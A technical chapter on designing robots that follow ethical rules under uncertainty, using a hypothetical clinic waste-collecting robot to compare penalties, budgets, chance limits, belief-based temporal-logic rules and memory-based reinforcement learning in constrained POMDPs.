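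This approach suits the clinic's uncertainty better than the ordered bolts, but the planner needs to know the transition and observation probabilities, and it plans for a fixed number of steps. Because it first minimises the expected amount of serious violation, it could also keep a robot in the garage. In the reported tests, a method for choosing which beliefs to plan for halved the computing time on the hardest problem without making the plans worse.

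### Choosing how far a rule may bend

A penalty is reasonable if someone can defend the rate at which it trades rule violations against task performance. In the clinic's soft rule, the designers treat one wasted move as equal to ten moves during which infectious waste sits in a hallway. The clinic's hygiene officer might reject that trade, but would have to read the reward function to discover it. Penalties suit minor matters that can already be measured on the same scale as the task, such as noise or a few seconds of inconvenience.

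For a harm that the clinic can reduce but not eliminate, a budget is easier to defend. A manager can approve a limit such as "no more than one missed deadline in a thousand detections", and an inspector can check it against the robot's records. However, the quantity being limited has to match the harm. Counting missed deadlines, unlike averaging waiting times, protects against a single very long wait. If the same few people would bear most of the breaches, they need their own budget.

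A ranking works well when, as in the harbour, the rules conflict only occasionally and the robot can usually satisfy the most important one completely. If every useful action carries a small risk of breaking the top rule, the designers have to state how much risk they will accept, which adds a budget to the ranking.

A hard limit is most justified when a breach would cause grave or irreversible harm to someone who has a right not to suffer it, so that no benefit to others could justify the breach. A hard limit also removes the temptation to adjust a weight when the robot seems slow. But it is workable only if the robot always has a compliant action and can identify it. Designers can sometimes ensure this by changing the building. If the storage room door is closed, a robot that slips sideways hits the door and stays in the hallway, so the ban on entering can be absolute without hindering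 deliveries.

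## When the robot cannot tell whether it is breaking the rule

Closing a door can keep the clinic robot out of the storage room, but to follow the waste rule, the robot has to identify what is inside a bin. Xiao and colleagues assume that the robot receives every label correctly, whereas a real sensor would sometimes miss a used specimen container or mistake a harmless wrapper for one. The robot would then have to act on the probability that the rule applies, and its designers would have to decide how much risk of a breach to accept.

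### Position, trigger and breach

A robot may not know where it is, whether the conditions for a duty are met, or whether it has already broken the rule. These three kinds of uncertainty cause different problems.

Uncertainty about its position can lead the robot to break rules such as the storage ban. Suppose two cells look identical, but a left turn leads to a patient from one and into the storage room from the other. If the robot's belief assigns 90% probability to the first cell and 10% to the second, turning left carries a 10% risk of breaking the rule. A planner can weigh that risk against the delay of first driving somewhere the robot recognises. A learning algorithm that can't distinguish the two cells gives the turn a single average value. If the reward for turning left is +1 in the first cell and −5 in the second, the average is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$. If the reward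 for standing still is 0, the robot learns to turn left and enters the storage room on one turn in ten.

A robot that knows exactly where it is can still be uncertain whether a duty has been triggered. At the bin, it doesn't know whether it has a duty to go to the front desk, so the planner has to assign that duty a probability. In training, the designers have to choose what the penalty depends on. If they penalise the robot for driving on after an alarm, it learns to obey the sensor. It is then penalised for ignoring false alarms but not for leaving behind a hazardous load that the sensor missed. A penalty that protects patients has to depend on the bin's true contents, which a simulator can supply.

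Outside the simulator, the robot may never find out that it left a hazardous load behind. A contrary-to-duty rule such as "report any load you missed" then has no effect, because the robot doesn't know it applies. A robot that keeps learning after deployment also receives no penalty for the mistake. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan et al., 2026) proves bounds on the average reward loss and average constraint violation of a learning algorithm for CPOMDPs, but the algorithm receives the true cost after every step. This suits training in simulation, or costs the robot can measure, such as battery use, but the robot receives no such signal when it misses a specimen container.

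Hidden labels also affect the automaton that tracks a hard limit. Wang and colleagues treat the automaton's state as known. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) use a product model in which labels occur with some probability, but a label can be random and still reach the robot correctly, as the waste label does in the clinic. A robot that may misread labels needs a joint belief over its cell $s$ and the automaton state $q$. After action $a$ and reading $o$, the new belief is

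$$b'(s',q') \propto \sum_{s,q} b(s,q)\,T(s,a,s') \sum_{l:\ \delta(q,l)=q'} P_L(s',l)\,O(s',l,o).$$

Here $P_L$ is the label probability from the product model, and $O(s',l,o)$ is the probability of the reading $o$ in cell $s'$ when that cell carries the labels $l$. The symbol $\propto$ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to one. The robot also cannot be certain whether it has breached the rule, so it assigns a probability to that.

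### A waste sensor that makes mistakes

This example adds a hypothetical sensor to the clinic case. The bin holds hazardous waste on 10% of visits, as before. The sensor raises an alarm for 90% of hazardous loads and for 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 visits.

| Load | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
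| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the probability of hazardous waste is 90/135, or about 67%, so one in three trips to the desk is unnecessary. Without an alarm, the probability is 10/865, or about 1.2%.

That may seem low enough to ignore on a single pass, but the risk builds up. If passes are independent and the robot drives on after each silent reading, the chance that it leaves hazardous waste behind at least once in 100 silent passes is

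$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{10}{865}\right)^{100} \approx 0.69.$$

For an automaton with a trap state, this means that the robot should be 69% sure that it is already in the "breached" state. Because it can earn no further reward in that state, this belief cuts its incentive to follow the rule from then on to less than a third of what it was. In a simulator, the missing reward would reveal the breach, but in a working clinic nobody would know that the robot was no longer eligible for reward.

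Independence is a strong assumption. If the sensor consistently overlooks one type of container, and a ward uses that type all week, the misses come in clusters. The expected number of misses stays the same, but they fall in fewer weeks, with several in each.

### Three limits on the same risk

A designer can limit breaches under uncertainty in three ways. Let $N$ be the number of hazardous loads the robot leaves behind during a shift of 100 visits. An expected-cost limit requires $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$ for some budget $d$. A chance limit requires $\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \delta$ for some accepted risk $\delta$. Almost-sure avoidance requires $\Pr(N \ge 1) = 0$.

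The next table applies these limits to three policies. In one, the robot reads the sensor twice and takes the load to the desk if either reading is an alarm. The errors in the two readings are independent. The figures exclude slips.

| Policy | Expected misses | Chance of any miss | Trips to the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust one reading | 1.0 | 63% | 13.5 |
| Trust two readings | 0.1 | 9.5% | 18.7 |
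| Take every load | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The chance for the first policy is 63% here, lower than the 69% above, because only about 86 or 87 of the 100 visits are silent. Trusting one reading meets a budget of one missed load per shift but fails a chance limit of 10%, which the robot can meet by reading the sensor twice. Only taking every load to the desk achieves almost-sure avoidance, and nine in ten of those trips are unnecessary.

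The chance of at least one miss never exceeds the expected number of misses, so a budget of 0.1 expected misses guarantees a chance of at most 10%. The converse doesn't hold, because a robot with a 10% chance of any miss might leave behind 20 loads whenever it goes wrong, which makes the expected number of misses 2.

Almost-sure avoidance ignores how likely a breach is. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, study robots that must reach a goal with probability one and with zero probability of entering a forbidden state. Whether a suitable policy exists from a given belief depends only on the belief support, the set of states to which the belief assigns nonzero probability. In the clinic, a hazardous load remains possible whether or not the alarm sounds, so a robot that must avoid every miss has to treat the two readings alike, even if the sensor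 catches 99.99% of hazardous loads.

In return, an almost-sure guarantee still holds when the estimated probabilities are wrong. If 20% of loads were hazardous instead of 10%, the first two policies would miss twice as many, but the robot that takes every load would still miss none. The designers only need to know which moves and readings are possible, which is also why this kind of limit suits a shield.

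### How an average can excuse a known breach

An expected-cost limit can permit breaches that the robot knows about. If the clinic had a perfect sensor, alarms occurred on one visit in ten, and the limit was an average of 0.1 missed loads per visit, the robot could ignore every alarm and still meet the limit. It would know for certain each time that it was leaving infectious waste in the hallway. The limit would allow this because it averages over all visits, including those on which the bin holds nothing dangerous.

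Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found that this behaviour is common in CPOMDPs. In their example, a rover must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels, which incurs a cost of 10. Tunnel B is clear. The budget allows an expected cost of at most 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time about whether tunnel A is rocky.

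If the sensor reports rocks, the rover's belief in rocks rises to 80% and the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The best CPOMDP policy enters the tunnel anyway. The opposite report is equally likely and leads to an expected cost of 2, so the average at the start is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$. Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction". A better algorithm would not remove it, because the limit itself applies only to the rover's initial belief.

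Their remedy is to apply the budget $\hat{c}$ at every point the robot can reach. After any history $h_t$ of actions and observations, the policy must satisfy

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_C^{\pi}(b_t) \le \hat{c},$$

where $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost incurred so far and $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ is the expected cost still to come under policy $\pi$. The discount $\gamma^t$ expresses that future cost in the units of the original budget. When the sensor reports rocks, the rover has spent nothing, but tunnel A would bring the total to 8. It has to take tunnel B.

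If these recursive limits can be met at all, some optimal policy never randomises. Under the ordinary budget for waiting waste, the robot took one load straight to the desk and left an identical one waiting, which a recursive budget never requires.

Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm with several CPOMDP algorithms on six problems, and theirs never broke the recursive limit. A leading CPOMDP algorithm broke it in 36% to 75% of trials. These rates fairly indicate how common the behaviour is, but they don't measure the algorithm's quality, because it was solving a different problem. Making that algorithm replan after every observation did not reliably help, since the violation rate fell to zero in the smallest problem but rose from 51% to 78% in another. The stricter recursive limit reduced the reward by less than 2% in one problem and by more than a third in another.

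Suppose the recursive budget in the clinic with the faulty sensor is one expected miss per shift, without discounting. Each time the robot trusts a silent reading, it uses 0.0116 of the budget. It can do so 86 times and must then take every remaining load to the desk. An ordinary budget would let it keep trusting silent readings, because shifts with fewer of them would offset this one.

The recursive limit still applies to expected values, and it permits a breach caused by the robot's uncertainty. $W$ uses the robot's belief at the time, so if a nurse later found one of the missed loads, the account would still show a cost of 0.0116 for that visit. The algorithm also requires a known model, handles only one kind of cost, and may never finish on some problems.

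### Rules about the belief itself

Designers can also write the belief into the rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* uses inequality linear temporal logic (iLTL), in which the basic statements are inequalities about the belief instead of labels on states. A version of the waste rule could be

$$\Box\big(b(\text{Waste}) > 0.05 \rightarrow \Diamond_{8}\; b(\text{FD}) > 0.95\big).$$

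Whenever the robot believes there is more than a 5% chance that the bin it is visiting holds hazardous waste, it must become more than 95% sure within eight steps that it has reached the front desk. An alarm raises the estimated chance of hazardous waste to 67%, which triggers this requirement. If no alarm sounds, the estimate falls to 1.2%, which is too low to trigger it.

The automaton for such a rule takes the robot's belief as input. The robot calculates this belief itself, so it can always tell whether it is complying, but the belief may be wrong. Suppose the sensor misses 30% of hazardous loads, while the robot's model uses a rate of 10%. The true probability of waste after the sensor stays silent is then 3.4%, and the robot leaves behind three times as many hazardous loads as its designers expected without breaking the rule. This is a particular concern when the robot has to estimate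 the transition and observation probabilities, because the belief update uses both.

A limit on the belief at every step also doesn't limit the risk over a whole shift. All 100 silent passes in the earlier example satisfy the rule, although the chance of at least one miss is 69%. The example formula in the iLTL paper similarly differs from its description in the text. The description limits the probability of staying forever in an unsafe area and requires a high probability of staying forever at the goal. The formula instead puts thresholds on the belief at each step and joins the two parts with "or", so a robot that never approached its goal could satisfy it by staying away from the unsafe area.

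Thresholds also cause problems for the algorithm, which represents values over beliefs with flat surfaces and relies on a lemma that these values are convex and piecewise linear. If a belief of 4.9% satisfies a rule and a belief of 5.1% permanently breaks it, the chance of satisfying the rule can drop suddenly between them. A convex function can't jump inside its domain, so the lemma fails for such rules.

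### When looking becomes part of the duty

The threshold determines whether the robot benefits from not reading the sensor. Before it reads the sensor, its belief that the bin holds hazardous waste is 10%. If the duty to take a load to the desk starts at 50%, a robot that never reads the sensor never has that duty. If the duty starts at 5%, the same robot has to take every load to the desk, and reading the sensor is the easiest way to avoid most of those trips. A belief-based rule therefore needs either a threshold below the robot's initial belief or a separate duty to read the sensor. The clinic's soft penalty discourages reading the sensor because it starts only when the robot detects waste.

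Suppose the first reading was silent, a second reading carries a penalty of 0.1, a trip to the desk carries a penalty of 0.4, and the designers set a penalty of $M$ for each missed load. Looking again is then worthwhile for a middle range of $M$.

| Next step after a silent reading | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Drive on | $0.0116M$ |
| Read again and go to the desk only after an alarm | $0.124 + 0.0012M$ |
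| Go straight to the desk | $0.4$ |

The robot should drive on if the penalty $M$ is below about 12, read again if it is between 12 and 239, and go straight to the desk if it is higher. When the penalty is small, a second reading isn't worth the time, and when it is very large, leaving the bin is too risky even after checking it twice.

Instead of setting $M$, the designers can require a minimum level of evidence. If the robot may leave the bin only when its belief that waste is present is below 0.5%, one reading that detects no waste isn't enough. A second such reading lowers the belief to 0.12%, provided that its errors are independent of the first reading's. A second reading from the same angle may add almost nothing, because the same wrapper still covers the same container. The rule could therefore also require the robot to move to another side of the bin.

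Slowing down helps in a similar way when the robot is unsure of its position or of what lies ahead, because it gets more readings before it commits to a move. A driver approaching a parked van that may hide a pedestrian slows down for the same reason. Asking a person can achieve more than either method. A nurse who opens the bin can rule out hazardous waste completely, while the sensor never can. A clinic that wants almost-sure avoidance without 90 unnecessary trips per shift therefore needs an inspection that never misses anything, and has to accept the interruptions.

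### What a planner can compute

Partial observability also limits what any algorithm can do, to a degree that depends on the problem. When the robot sees the full state, an algorithm can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that with partial observation and a finite number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. With no observations at all, it is NP-complete.

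The PSPACE result applies when the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, and it doesn't restrict how the policy is written. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that requiring the policy to have a short description puts the problem in the class $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, which lies within PSPACE.

*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) summarises results showing that some questions become undecidable if the run has no end. No algorithm can always approximate the best achievable probability of reaching a goal, or determine whether the robot can bring that probability arbitrarily close to one. Discounted reward is easier to approximate, because a planner can ignore the distant future with only a small error. But no algorithm can always determine exactly whether some policy exceeds a given discounted reward.

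Almost-sure questions, about whether a policy can satisfy a requirement with probability 1, are easier to answer. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) showed in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* which of these questions an algorithm can answer when the model is known and the policy may use unlimited memory.

| Requirement, with probability one | Example in the clinic | Does a policy exist? |
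|---|---|---|
| Never enter certain states | Stay out of the storage room | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach certain states at least once | Reach the charger | EXPTIME-complete |
| Visit certain states infinitely often | Keep returning to the charger | EXPTIME-complete |
| Visit certain states only finitely often | At some point, stop entering the storage room for good | Undecidable |
| Any LTL formula | Any combination of the above | Undecidable |

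An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved, but every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. The policy may also need exponential memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) proves that the problems in the last two rows also become EXPTIME-complete if the policy may use only finite memory.

The clinic's hard formula combines rooms to avoid, deadlines to meet and places to visit infinitely often, so it is one of the decidable cases. The practical obstacle is the number of possible belief supports, which is 65,535 for sixteen cells. Adding one hidden yes-or-no fact, such as whether the bin holds waste, gives 32 states and about 4.3 billion supports, although the sensor readings rule many of them out.

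Belief supports can also give wrong results for rules other than avoiding or reaching states. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and no useful observations. The robot starts in one state and almost surely ends up in the other, but the rule requires it to eventually stay out of that second state, so it is certain to fail. However, its belief support contains both states from its first move onwards, and a natural way of evaluating supports counts this as success.

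These difficulties largely disappear if the robot sometimes learns its exact state. In what Asadi and colleagues call a revealing POMDP, every visit to a state has some chance of revealing that state with certainty. They prove that exponential time is then enough to handle every LTL requirement, including approximating the best probability of satisfying it. Belly and colleagues give exact algorithms for some requirements under a weaker condition, in which the robot is certain to learn its state again and again whatever it does.

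The clinic meets neither condition as it stands, because some of its cells always look the same and the faulty sensor never proves that a bin is safe. Even the 10 by 10 grid, where the robot reads its position correctly 90% of the time, is not revealing, because each reading could also have come from a neighbouring cell. Beacons that sometimes go undetected but never give a false position would solve the problem for position, and an occasional inspection by a nurse could solve it for the waste.

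All of these algorithms need a correct model. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) examines models whose probabilities are uncertain. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can decide almost-sure reachability in such models, or whether one can decide if certain states can be visited infinitely often.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible, because acting perfectly on any major ethical theory leads to intractable or undecidable problems, partly due to partially observable environments. These results rule out a general method that always finds the best action, but they concern the worst case, so planning for a particular 16-cell clinic may still be feasible. They also raise the question of what duties an agent with limited information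 can reasonably be held to.

### Facts or evidence

Suppose the sensor does not go off, the robot drives on, and the bin turns out to contain infectious waste. Whether the robot broke its rule depends on whether the rule is judged by the facts or by the evidence. Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) distinguishes acts that are wrong in a fact-relative sense from those that are wrong in an evidence-relative sense. Leaving the load was wrong in the fact-relative sense, but it was wrong in the evidence-relative sense only if a 1.2% risk was too high.

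A well-known argument for the evidence-relative view comes from a 1991 paper by Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A would relieve it partially. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Clearly, the doctor should prescribe drug A, even though the doctor knows it isn't the best option given all the facts.

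Asking a nurse to open the bin is like drug A. If the load is harmless, the best action is to drive on, and if it is hazardous, the best action is to take it to the desk. Asking is never the best action given the facts, because it takes time and a robot that knew what was in the bin would have no reason to ask. A rule that required the best action given the facts would therefore never require the robot to look again, slow down or ask, whereas an evidence-relative rule can require all three.

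In a 2010 defence of objectivism about moral obligation, the fact-relative view, Peter Graham replied that a conscientious doctor cares about how serious a wrong might be as well as about avoiding wrongs. On his view, prescribing drug A is a minor wrong that avoids the risk of a grave one. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished wronging someone from being at fault. In her example, a man flips a light switch at home and, through a freak chain of events, burns his neighbour. She held that he infringes the neighbour's rights even though nobody could have expected him to foresee the injury.

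The two views can lead to the same behaviour. A robot that minimises the expected seriousness of its factual breaches and a robot with a suitable evidence-relative rule will both ask the nurse whenever the risk justifies the interruption. The views differ over what counts as a breach. If only the evidence matters, the robot complied and the clinic has nothing to record, even if a cleaner was pricked by a needle in that bin. The cleaner still needs treatment and an explanation, and has a complaint against the clinic even if all the robot's probabilities were correct.

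The evidence-relative view also needs a standard for which evidence counts. The standard has to include evidence the robot could have gathered with reasonable effort, because otherwise a robot with its sensor switched off would have few duties. The designers have to decide how much effort is reasonable.

A robot can't act on facts it can't detect, so the rule that selects its actions has to depend on its evidence. The clinic's records, though, should show what the bins actually contained, which staff could check by opening a random sample of those the sensor had passed as safe. If 5% of them held hazardous waste instead of the expected 1.2%, the robot would still have followed its rule every time, but its designers would have to correct the sensor model the rule relies on.

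## Training a planner that has to remember

When the clinic robot detects hazardous waste in a bin, it has a duty to remove the waste, and that duty continues after the robot leaves the bin. Its sensors then detect only walls, hallways, doors and windows, so a policy that used only those readings would make the same move whether or not a hazardous load was waiting. The robot therefore needs a memory, but it can't store everything, because its history of actions and observations grows with every move.

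If the designers know the transition and observation probabilities, the exact belief can replace the history without loss. Otherwise, the robot can keep a window of its most recent readings or use a recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its output back into itself at the next step. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, call any such memory an agent state. The robot updates it from the previous agent state, its last action and the new observation, without needing a model of the environment.

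Q-learning runs on an agent state $z$ just as it does on a true state, but what it learns can depend on how the robot explored. Sinha and colleagues study a version with an extra term that encourages exploration. They prove that, under mild conditions, it converges to the solution of an artificial MDP with the reward

$$r_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s r(s,a)\,\zeta_\mu(s \mid z),$$

where $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ is the long-run probability that the true state is $s$ when the memory is $z$ and the robot follows the exploration policy $\mu$.

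In the earlier example of two identical cells, a left turn was worth 0.4 on average because the robot was in the safe cell 90% of the time. If a different exploration policy put it there only 80% of the time, the average would fall to −0.2 and the robot would learn to stand still, even though the building and the rule were the same. A memory that separates the two cells removes the problem. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) relates the quality of the learned policy to how much information the memory leaves out.

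### Recurrent Q-learning

Li and colleagues' method gives a neural network the robot's last five observations and the last three states of the automaton that tracks the task. The automaton history gains a new entry only when the automaton changes state. Each history goes through its own long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, a recurrent layer with gates that control what it keeps and discards. Fully connected layers then combine the two results and output one Q value for each possible move.

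The algorithm uses two copies of this network. The evaluation network $Q_E$ learns continually, while the target network $Q_T$ stays fixed and receives a copy of the other's weights every 50 steps. Without the fixed copy, the network would be learning from targets that shifted with each of its own corrections. After each move, the algorithm stores the old records, the move, the reward and the new records in a replay memory. It regularly draws 32 of these experiences at random and computes

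$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_E(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{q},a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_T(\mathbf{o}',\mathbf{q}',a') - Q_E(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{q},a)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are the records of observations and automaton states. This is the Q-learning update for a table, with the two records in place of the state. Training adjusts the weights of $Q_E$ to shrink the gap in brackets. The robot mostly makes the move with the highest estimated value and sometimes makes a random one. In the grid worlds with temporal-logic tasks, training took 15,000 episodes of 600 steps, or nine million moves.

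Although an LSTM can in principle carry information through a whole run, this one processes only five observations at a time, so anything older is kept only in the automaton record. The input also leaves out the robot's moves. In the four-cell corridor from the first section, two moves east made the eastern end the most likely position, but without a record of those moves, two identical readings don't indicate either end.

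The robot also moves randomly until it has collected five observations, even when it follows a finished policy. This is an avoidable risk next to the open door of a storage room, because the robot could stand still instead, as the two robots in Li and colleagues' warehouse simulation do.

### Automaton states or labels

For a robot that doesn't know its task, the second record holds the last three labels instead of automaton states. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of record on a grid where the robot had to visit places marked *a* and then places marked *b*, repeatedly. In one version, each event occurred at its own places with probability 0.9 and at the other event's places with probability 0.1. Both robots learned the task and collected similar rewards, but the robot with the label record occasionally went to the *b* places first, where it had a small chance of finding event *a*.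 Li and colleagues never observed this in the robot that knew its task, but they don't report how often the other robot did it.

The choice matters more for duties. Suppose the robot detects waste and then receives three other labels, for a delivery, the charger and the equipment room. The waste label has dropped out of the record, so the network cannot infer from its input that a load is still waiting. An automaton for the "until" version of the waste rule would register a breach at the delivery. An automaton for a rule that allows the delay would stay in the "due" state until the robot reached the desk, and the latest entry in the record is always the current state. Designers who want a robot to keep track of a duty should therefore give it the automaton, even if it could learn the task from labels.

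### Which network remembers best

Li and colleagues tested their choice of an LSTM on a simpler problem, in which the robot only had to reach a goal on a 10 by 10 grid. They compared it with a convolutional network, which slides small filters over its input to pick out local patterns, and with a fully connected network. Over 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, the LSTM learned faster and collected more reward.

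This evidence is limited to one graph of reward curves. The task had no ethical rule or temporal formula, and the robot read its position correctly nine times in ten, so memory mattered less than it does in the clinic. Later work on other problems had similar results. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compared memory architectures on Atari video games. LSTMs performed best, slightly ahead of transformers and Mamba, two newer designs for processing sequences, although more tuning might change the order.

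Training can also become unstable when the recorded sequence is too long or too short, according to Li and colleagues, who recommend choosing the length for each problem. In their virtual office, a robot that could look in all four directions got 13 distinct readings across 16 cells. When it could look in only one random direction at each step, it went back and forth in the hallway several times before heading for the printer room.

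### Planning with a simulator and a budget

Recurrent Q-learning maximises reward and sets no limit on breaches. A robot with a simulator can instead plan while it moves and include such a limit in its search. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents a method of this kind. The planner only needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation, a reward and a cost. It doesn't need the underlying probabilities.

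Before each move, the planner draws a possible current state that fits the robot's history and simulates a run from there. It repeats this many times and builds a tree of actions and observations, recording the average reward and cost that follow each action. The search favours actions with a high score, which is the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the average cost, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The planner adjusts $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, as it searches. If several actions score about equally, the planner chooses among them at random, with probabilities that make the expected cost match the budget.

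Lee and colleagues tested the tree search on a simulated rover that collects rock samples with a cost limit of 1. On a problem with 12,544 states, an earlier linear-programming method, given ten minutes to plan, returned a policy with a cost of 1.20. The tree search kept the cost to 0.56 and earned over twice the reward. It also stayed within the limit on a problem with more than seven million states. In a fully observed version of the video game Pong, where the cost rose as the paddle moved away from the centre, it stayed within limits of 50 and 100. With a limit of 20, its cost was about 25, and it still lost by roughly 20 points to 2.

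The theoretical guarantee applies as the number of simulations goes to infinity, and it assumes that errors in the search's cost estimates shrink at a certain rate. So a robot that plans for one second before each move has no guarantee that its next action stays within the budget.

The limit is also an average, so it can permit the knowing breaches that Ho and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues describe resetting the budget after each move to the expected cost of the rest of the current plan. In the cave example, a report of rocks in tunnel A would raise the rover's budget from 5 to 8, exactly enough to enter the tunnel. Their pseudocode uses a different update that ignores the new observation and would leave the budget at 5.

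*ConstrainedZero* (2024) limits the probability of failure instead of the average cost, which suits rules where one breach is as bad as several. A neural network estimates that probability during the search, so the planner may exceed the limit if the estimate is wrong.

### Treating a window as a state

For learning without a model, Zaccaria and colleagues proved the first bounds that cover both lost reward and constraint violation after a finite amount of training in a CPOMDP. They keep a window of the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations,

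$$g_t = (o_{t-l}, a_{t-l}, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and treat each possible window as a state of a constrained MDP. Bayes' rule turns the contents of the window into a belief, and the window's reward and cost are averages under that belief. This model is finite and fully observed, so standard methods for constrained MDPs apply to it.

The published formula starts the belief in every window from the robot's initial distribution, as if the run had just begun. In the grid used for the experiments, the robot begins six moves from the goal, so the belief after a four-move window would give the goal zero probability. The experiments presumably used a broader starting belief, since the robot learned to reach the goal.

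A window is a good substitute for the full history only if older events soon stop mattering. Zaccaria and colleagues express this with an assumption known as uniform filter stability. It compares beliefs by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. For some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, any two histories $h$ and $h'$ must satisfy

$$\lVert b^{h,a,o} - b^{h',a,o} \rVert_{TV} \le (1-\kappa)\,\lVert b^{h} - b^{h'} \rVert_{TV}$$

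after the robot adds the same action $a$ and observation $o$ to both. After $l$ steps, at most $(1-\kappa)^l$ of the original disagreement remains.

Suppose a door opens or closes with probability 0.3 between readings, and each reading is right 90% of the time. One robot remembers the door as open and another as closed. The chance of a change moves both robots' beliefs towards 0.5, and the same new reading then moves them in the same direction. Bayes' rule gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.69 for this door, so the old memories become irrelevant after a few readings.

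*Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) gives a general test for this kind of forgetting:

$$(1-\delta(T))(2-\delta(O)) < 1.$$

Here $\delta$ is the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the possible outcomes overlap for the two most different starting states. For the door, the overlap is 0.6 for transitions and 0.2 for readings, so the product is 0.72 and the door passes. Noisier readings help in this test because a precise reading can preserve a difference between two beliefs. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026), which covers neural networks but no cost budget, notes that sufficiently informative observations can also provide stability.

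The condition must hold for every pair of histories, which *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) describes as overly restrictive and generally unavailable when an agent controls the system. Read strictly, the condition fails even in Zaccaria and colleagues' own grid, where one history leaves the robot certain it is at the start and another leaves it almost certain it is at the goal. One more move can't make those beliefs overlap by any fixed amount, so no $\kappa$ above zero works. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a weaker condition, in which the beliefs converge over several steps. The grid could meet this weaker condition, but perhaps only with a very small $\kappa$.

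### How long the window has to be

With filter stability, the expected discounted cost of any window policy differs between the window model and the real environment by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same bound applies to reward. The forgotten history causes an error of up to $2(1-\kappa)^l$ in the cost of each step. It also causes an error in the predicted observations, which affects all later costs, whose total can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$. Together, the two errors are at most $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)$ per step. Summing over a discounted run gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

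At a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is $200(1-\kappa)^l$. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, a ten-step window leaves an error of up to 0.195, and an eleven-step window brings the bound below 0.1. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, getting below 0.1 takes 73 steps. The number of possible windows grows much faster than the bound shrinks. With $|O|$ observations and $|A|$ actions, there are $|O|^{l+1}|A|^l$ full windows. The table uses the test grid's five observations and four actions.

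| Window length $l$ | Possible windows | Error bound, $\kappa = 0.5$ | Error bound, $\kappa = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 12.5 | 131 |
| 11 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.098 | 62.8 |
| 73 | 4.7 × 10⁹⁵ | Below 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.091 |

If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 10, so any bound above 10 is uninformative. A table with an entry for every window is feasible at length 4, but the bound at that length is uninformative for both values of $\kappa$. At length 11, such a table is impossible. Many windows never occur in practice, and a neural network can generalise across similar ones, but Zaccaria and colleagues' analysis covers only tables.

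### Why the budget has to be tighter

Suppose the real budget $d^o$ is 1 and the window error is 0.098. A policy that costs exactly 1 in the window model could cost 1.098 in the real environment. The designers can prevent this by training with a smaller budget,

$$d^g = d^o - \delta(l),$$

which is 0.902 here. Every policy that meets the smaller budget in the window model then meets the original one in reality.

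This works only if the task leaves some room. Zaccaria and colleagues assume the Slater condition, which requires a policy whose cost is at least some margin $\xi^o > 0$ below the budget. Tightening the budget uses up part of the margin, and the window error can use up the same amount again, which leaves

$$\xi^g = \xi^o - 2\delta(l).$$

The margin therefore has to exceed 0.195 in the example. A budget of zero leaves no margin, so the theorem excludes hard limits written that way.

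### The algorithm and its bounds

Training begins with a policy $\pi^0$ that picks every action with equal probability, and with a Lagrange multiplier of zero. In round $k$, the algorithm estimates the value $Q^k(g,a)$ of each action in each window, where the reward is the task reward minus $\lambda^k$ times the cost. It then shifts probability towards the better actions:

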